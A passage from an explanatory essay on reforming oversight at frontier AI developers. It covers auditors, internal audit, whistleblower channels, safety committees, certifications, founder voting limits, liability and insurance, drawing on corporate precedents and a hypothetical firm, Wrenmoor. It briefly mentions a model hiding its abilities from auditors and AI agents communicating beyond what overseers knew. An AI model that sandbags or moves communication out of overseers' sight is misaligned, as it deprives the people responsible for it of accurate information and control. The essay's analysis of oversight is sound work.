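The trustees and committees that oversee Anthropic and OpenAI, like an ordinary board, can act only if somebody tells them what is going wrong. Reformers have tried to fix this weakness and three others: the law seldom gives directors a definite duty to oversee dangers that are legal, a founder can replace directors who object, and companies rarely pay for most of the harm they do to outsiders. Wrenmoor could adopt some of the proposals by changing its charter or signing a contract, but others need legislation.

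### Boards that do not hear of a danger

#### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

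1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and hacking that nobody asked for.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that managers act on them.

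The fourth layer resembles the safety committee that Boeing set up after the 737 MAX crashes. At Wrenmoor, an outside auditor could have told the directors about the weak safeguard even if a manager had kept the test results from them.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

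These commitments are voluntary. The wording is weakest on directors, since each company only "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by January 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Mascellino reported that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Zuckerberg said that boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), but at Meta he has enough votes to choose the board himself.

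A company that breaks the accord violates no positive law, but the accord could help a shareholder in an oversight suit. An auditor's report to a board committee is a written warning to specific directors about a specific control, so those directors would struggle to claim later that they had not understood it. If a large developer copied the accord's terms into its published safety framework, California's SB 53 would require it to follow them.

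#### Who chooses the auditor

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main dangers. Desai's company sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but Facebook's history supports her objection. In 2012, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to hire an outside assessor. The accounting firm PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned during that time that Cambridge Analytica held its users' data.

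An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the choice of auditor can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a study reported in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group chose and paid their auditors as usual. For the other group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors chosen by the plants often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

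The experiment changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether a model is hiding its abilities, and an honest AI auditor can still be wrong. But the experiment is good evidence that auditors are more honest when the company they are checking doesn't choose and pay them.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which became public in October 2026, would let AI companies keep paying their evaluators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent risks to it within 72 hours, and their pay could not depend on their findings. That rules out a bonus for a good result, but an evaluator would still want its contract renewed. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines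 its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. After other safety advocates made similar complaints, Anthropic promised to revise its draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The main argument against assigning auditors centrally is that few people can assess a frontier model, and a government might choose people who can't. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, offers a compromise. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The act made the board's audit committee responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, and barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they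 audit. Wrenmoor's safety committee could adopt both rules without a new law.

#### Internal audit and staff channels

Unlike outside auditors, internal auditors are at the company all year. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed in 2023 that frontier developers set up internal audit teams that report to the board and are independent of senior managers. Seven of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues scored had published nothing about having such a team.

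WorldCom shows why it matters whom internal auditors report to. In 2002 its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, found that the company had disguised $3.8 billion of costs. When the finance chief asked her to postpone the work, she went to the chair of the board's audit committee. The directors learned of the fraud only after it had run for more than a year, and WorldCom went bankrupt the next month. AI developers would also have trouble finding auditors who understand the technology, but they could begin with checks that need little technical skill, such as whether monitoring was switched on during every test.

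Employees often learn of safety problems before directors do. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for an anonymous way to raise safety concerns with directors, regulators and independent experts. SB 53 now requires part of this. A large developer must give employees who work on critical safety risks an anonymous internal channel, and must share their reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, though it need not share a report with anyone accused in it. Quarterly sharing is slow, since at Wrenmoor the attack on the hospitals came barely five weeks after the April report.

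Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million reports to internal hotlines at American public companies, and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Better-run companies may simply encourage more reports, but the finding suggests that a busy hotline is not a sign of a company in trouble, which may reassure managers who fear that employees will use it to air grudges.

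Legal protection for whistleblowers has a poorer record. Richard Moberly found that in the first three years under Sarbanes-Oxley, employees who complained of retaliation won only 3.6% of the cases that government investigators decided. Rewards have brought in more evidence. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, and has paid out more than $2 billion. A similar program for AI would require bigger fines, because SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would yield a reward of at most $300,000, which many AI engineers earn in a few months.

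### Boards with no definite duty

SolarWinds' directors won their case partly because no law specified how the company had to manage cybersecurity. A statute could remove that defence for directors of AI developers by requiring each company to have a safety committee, or to have someone sign a statement that it has followed its safety rules.

#### Risk committees at banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Federal Reserve to make large banks set up risk committees. An independent director must chair the committee, at least one member must have managed risk at a large, complex firm, and the committee must meet at least quarterly. The chief risk officer reports to both the committee and the chief executive.

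There is some evidence for having the chief risk officer report directly to the board. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in 2012 that banks with this reporting line had better returns during the financial crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. Silicon Valley Bank is a counterexample. Its risk committee met 18 times in 2022, but the bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of that year, and it collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that managers had not given the board adequate information about the bank's risks and that the board had not held them accountable.

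A required committee therefore won't protect a company whose directors don't press for answers, but it would change the legal position of a board like SolarWinds'. If a statute required quarterly meetings, directors who knowingly skipped them would violate positive law, and a shareholder would no longer need facts as extreme as those in Glasscock's hypothetical.

#### Signed certifications

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, chief executives and chief financial officers must personally certify their company's financial reports and say that they have evaluated its controls. Someone who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. California's legislature passed similar rules for AI in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and a statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more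 senior.

Requiring directors to sign a certification makes it harder for them to stay ignorant on purpose. Shapira argues that courts require reporting systems mainly to combat wilful blindness, because directors have strong reasons not to learn about decisions that put profit first. A Wrenmoor director who had to certify that every required test took place would have to ask whether each one had.

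Prosecutors have found it hard to punish executives who falsely certify financial reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive they charged with doing so. He said his subordinates had hidden a $2.7 billion fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Executives also protect themselves by having subordinates sign similar statements, which can reduce certification to paperwork. However, when John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed a decade of research on the act in 2014, they found signs that financial reporting had improved, though they could not be sure how much the act had contributed.

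Civil penalties are easier to impose. New York's financial regulator requires companies to certify each year that they follow its cybersecurity rules. In 2021 the broker National Securities paid $3 million after certifying compliance although it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication, a basic login protection. Securities law can also make directors personally liable for documents they sign. In 2005, twelve former outside directors of WorldCom, who had signed its bond offering documents, agreed to pay almost $25 million of their own money, whereas no Facebook or Boeing director paid anything in the oversight settlements.

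A certificate works best when it states facts that directors can check. Directors asked to certify that a model is safe may either lie or resign, since nobody can be sure that it is. Wrenmoor's directors could honestly sign a statement that the company carried out each required test, that the safety committee received the results before release, and that it knows of no unreported incident.

#### What the FTC imposed on Facebook

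The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook combined most of these ideas at a founder-controlled company. It imposed a $5 billion fine and required an independent privacy committee of the board, whose members Zuckerberg could not remove alone. He and the company's privacy compliance officers had to certify compliance to the FTC every quarter, with possible civil and criminal penalties for false certification. An outside assessor, whom the FTC had a say in choosing, had to report to the committee.

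In May 2023 the FTC said that this assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme, and it accused the company of breaking the order. The stronger rules brought problems to light, which the previous assessor had failed to do, but in the FTC's view they didn't make Facebook comply. The FTC could impose these rules only because Facebook had allegedly broken an earlier order. An AI developer with a clean record would have to adopt similar rules voluntarily, unless legislators required them.

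### Boards that cannot resist a founder

#### Expiry dates for extra votes

If Wrenmoor adopted the seven-year limit that the Council of Institutional Investors recommends, Teague's share of the votes would eventually fall from 64% to 15%, and her directors would have to worry about what other shareholders thought.

Some companies have accepted an expiry date on their founders' extra votes. The founders of Groupon, a discount website, had shares with 150 votes each that became ordinary shares in 2016, five years after it went public. Will Shu, founder of the delivery company Deliveroo, had 20 votes per share for three years after its London listing in 2021. Both companies kept operating after the extra votes ended, but Groupon's shares had already lost most of their value by then, so an expiry date does not fix a failing business.

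Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon have argued that fixed dates for ending a founder's extra votes are arbitrary and can distort the founder's choices as the date approaches. A founder about to lose control might rush out a risky model to secure her legacy, or sell the company while she still can. Seven years is also a long time in AI. It might be better to end the extra votes if the founder's stake falls below, say, 10% of the equity. That would limit the gap between what she owns and what she controls, and she would have no fixed date to plan around, though she could delay the change by not selling.

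The Council asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq in 2018 to require seven-year limits on unequal voting rights at newly listed companies, and neither agreed. The Securities and Exchange Commission probably can't impose them itself, because a federal court struck down its rule on shareholder voting rights in 1990. Britain introduced a five-year limit for companies in its top listing category in 2021, then dropped it for founders in 2024 to attract more listings. Exchanges compete for companies, as states do, so any exchange that acts alone risks losing founders to its rivals.

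#### Directors whom outside shareholders elect

Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani proposed in 2017 that public investors should have a say in electing or removing some of the independent directors at controlled companies. Italy reserves at least one board seat at each listed company for a candidate of minority shareholders. In the United States, the Ochs-Sulzberger family controls The New York Times Company, but holders of its ordinary public shares elect about 30% of the board. In 2008 two investment funds that had bought many of these shares won two seats through an agreement with the company, which they could not have done at Wrenmoor.

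Three such directors on Wrenmoor's board of nine would still lose any vote in which Teague's six opposed them. But they could inspect company records that shareholders can't see, put objections in the minutes and question the auditor without worrying that Teague would replace them. They would be most useful as a majority of the safety committee, particularly if it had the power to delay a release.

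One objection is that outside investors may choose directors who want faster releases and higher profits. Nothing in the reform prevents that, and the funds' record on AI safety is too short to show whether they would. The reform would also make it harder for a pension fund suing Teague to show that five of the nine directors were disqualified, because directors who owe her nothing can judge the suit fairly. But the fund could instead ask the board to sue, and three of its members would have good reason to take the request seriously.

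#### One vote per share on safety

A founder could keep her extra votes on most matters but have only one vote per share on a few. Hong Kong's stock exchange has required something like this since 2018 for listed companies that have shares with extra votes. Every share in these companies carries one vote on appointing or removing independent directors, choosing auditors, changing the company's constitution or winding it up. The phone maker Xiaomi was the first to list under these rules.

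Wrenmoor could apply the same principle to electing the safety committee, hiring the safety auditor and moving to another state. It should leave decisions on particular releases to the board, since shareholders know too little about the models and a vote can take weeks to arrange. The effect would depend heavily on how much the founder owns. Teague would have 15% of the votes on these questions and Zuckerberg about 13.5%, but Musk would still have about 46% at SpaceX. If all shareholders voted, holders of about 93% of the other shares would have to vote against him to defeat him.

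A short list in the charter, like Hong Kong's, avoids most arguments about which votes count. Without one, critics could say, lawyers would keep arguing over the question because safety affects almost everything an AI developer does. However, Hong Kong adopted its rule to protect investors' money, and the rule has no track record on product safety.

All three reforms are difficult to impose once a company is public, because its founder's votes usually decide whether its charter changes. Investors have the most influence before the company goes public, when it needs their money. Large customers could also make the reforms a condition of a contract.

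### Harm to outsiders

#### Wider liability

A board that expects its company to pay only $5 billion of the damages from a $100 billion disaster will accept too much risk. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that developers should pay for harm from dangerous AI systems even if nobody can prove negligence. He also wants courts to award extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes, because victims of a real catastrophe might never collect.

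Suppose Wrenmoor releases a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $100 billion disaster that would bankrupt the company. The expected harm is $100 million. The same flaw has a 10% chance of causing a small accident, such as the attack on the hospital group. To make Wrenmoor pay for the expected harm in advance, a court would add $100 million ÷ 0.1, or $1 billion, to the hospitals' compensation if the small accident happened.

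The extra damages are simple to calculate, but the inputs are hard to estimate. No court could say with confidence whether the chance of disaster was one in a thousand or one in a million, and the damages would change by a factor of a thousand depending on which it chose. Blycha and colleagues object more broadly to strict liability, warning that it could hold back the use of AI agents if companies have no practical way to manage and insure the risk.

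Shipowners gave a similar warning about a law that Congress passed in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez spill. The law made tanker owners liable for spills without proof of negligence, up to a limit in most cases, and required them to show that they could pay. The clubs that insure most of the world's ships refused to provide the guarantees, and shipowners predicted that oil deliveries would stop. New insurers provided the guarantees, and deliveries continued. Spills in American waters fell sharply in the following years, partly because the law also required double hulls. Insurers could use decades of spills to set their prices, but they have no comparable record for advanced AI.

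#### Compulsory insurance

Liability has little effect on a company that can't pay the damages, but mandatory insurance would make it pay for the risk beforehand. If Wrenmoor had to insure $25 billion of the possible harm from its early release, then given the 1% chance of disaster, the premium would be at least $250 million, which is more than the $200 million it hoped to earn.

Nuclear power has the best-known scheme. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of an American reactor site must buy private insurance, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the limits. The shared fund gives every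 owner a reason to care about the worst-run plant. A similar fund for AI companies would give Wrenmoor's rivals a reason to worry about its tests.

The cap is the scheme's weak point, because it lets owners ignore the largest possible losses. An AI scheme would face the same limit, since Anthropic has warned that a catastrophe could exceed what the insurance industry can cover. Insurance would therefore help most with medium-sized disasters. It also depends on insurers being able to tell careful developers from careless ones. Desai describes an early attempt to do this, which combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with a certification of its AI agents and retests them every quarter.

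#### Sanctions on named executives

Since 2016, British banks have needed regulators' approval for their senior managers, each of whom has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager if he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. They don't have to prove bad faith, and it doesn't matter who owns the bank's shares.

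Two British banking cases resemble the problems of AI developers. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former technology chief of TSB, £81,620 for not making sure that a key supplier was ready for a computer upgrade, which failed and locked many customers out of their accounts. American regulators have similar powers over banks. In 2020 John Stumpf, the former head of Wells Fargo, accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million fine over the bank's fake accounts scandal.

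For AI, the written statements might be more useful than the fines. When an internal service failed at OpenAI in early July 2026, the leaders handling the failure didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. A named person responsible for every test environment would have had a strong reason to find out. A ban might also help, because Teague could not use her votes to overturn it.

Opponents worry that capable people will refuse the jobs or spend their time keeping records to protect themselves from blame. Allen made the same argument about directors in *Caremark*. British banks have still found managers, and most banks that the Bank of England's regulatory arm surveyed in 2020 thought the rules had improved behaviour, although banks have some incentive to give their regulator a favourable answer. Sanctions have been rare, and in 2025 the government proposed to make the rules less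 burdensome. The larger obstacle in the United States is that no federal agency has the power to approve or ban executives of AI companies.

### What each reform would repair

In the table, "mainly" marks the weakness that a reform addresses most directly, and "partly" a weakness it would reduce.

| Reform | Board not told | No definite duty | Founder too strong | Harm to outsiders | By contract or charter? | Legislation needed? |
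|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | Mainly | | | | Yes, by contract | Only to make it compulsory or assign auditors centrally |
| Internal audit reporting to directors | Mainly | | | | Yes; a board decision is enough | Only to make it compulsory |
| Protected staff channels | Mainly | | Partly | | Yes, in company policy and employment contracts | For rewards and stronger penalties for retaliation |
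| Safety committee | Partly | Mainly | | | Yes, in the charter or bylaws | To create a duty at every developer |
| Signed certification | Partly | Mainly | | | Yes, as a promise to investors or customers | For fines and criminal penalties |
| Expiry dates for extra votes | | | Mainly | | Yes, if the founder agrees | To impose it on founders, unless stock exchanges do |
| Directors elected by outside shareholders | Partly | | Mainly | | Yes, if the founder agrees | To impose it on founders, unless stock exchanges do |
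| One vote per share on safety | | | Mainly | | Yes, if the founder agrees | To impose it on founders, unless stock exchanges do |
| Wider liability | | | | Mainly | Only towards customers and partners | Yes, unless courts extend existing law |
| Compulsory insurance | Partly | | | Mainly | A company can buy cover voluntarily | Yes |
| Sanctions on named executives | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mainly | No, though a company can name who is responsible | Yes |
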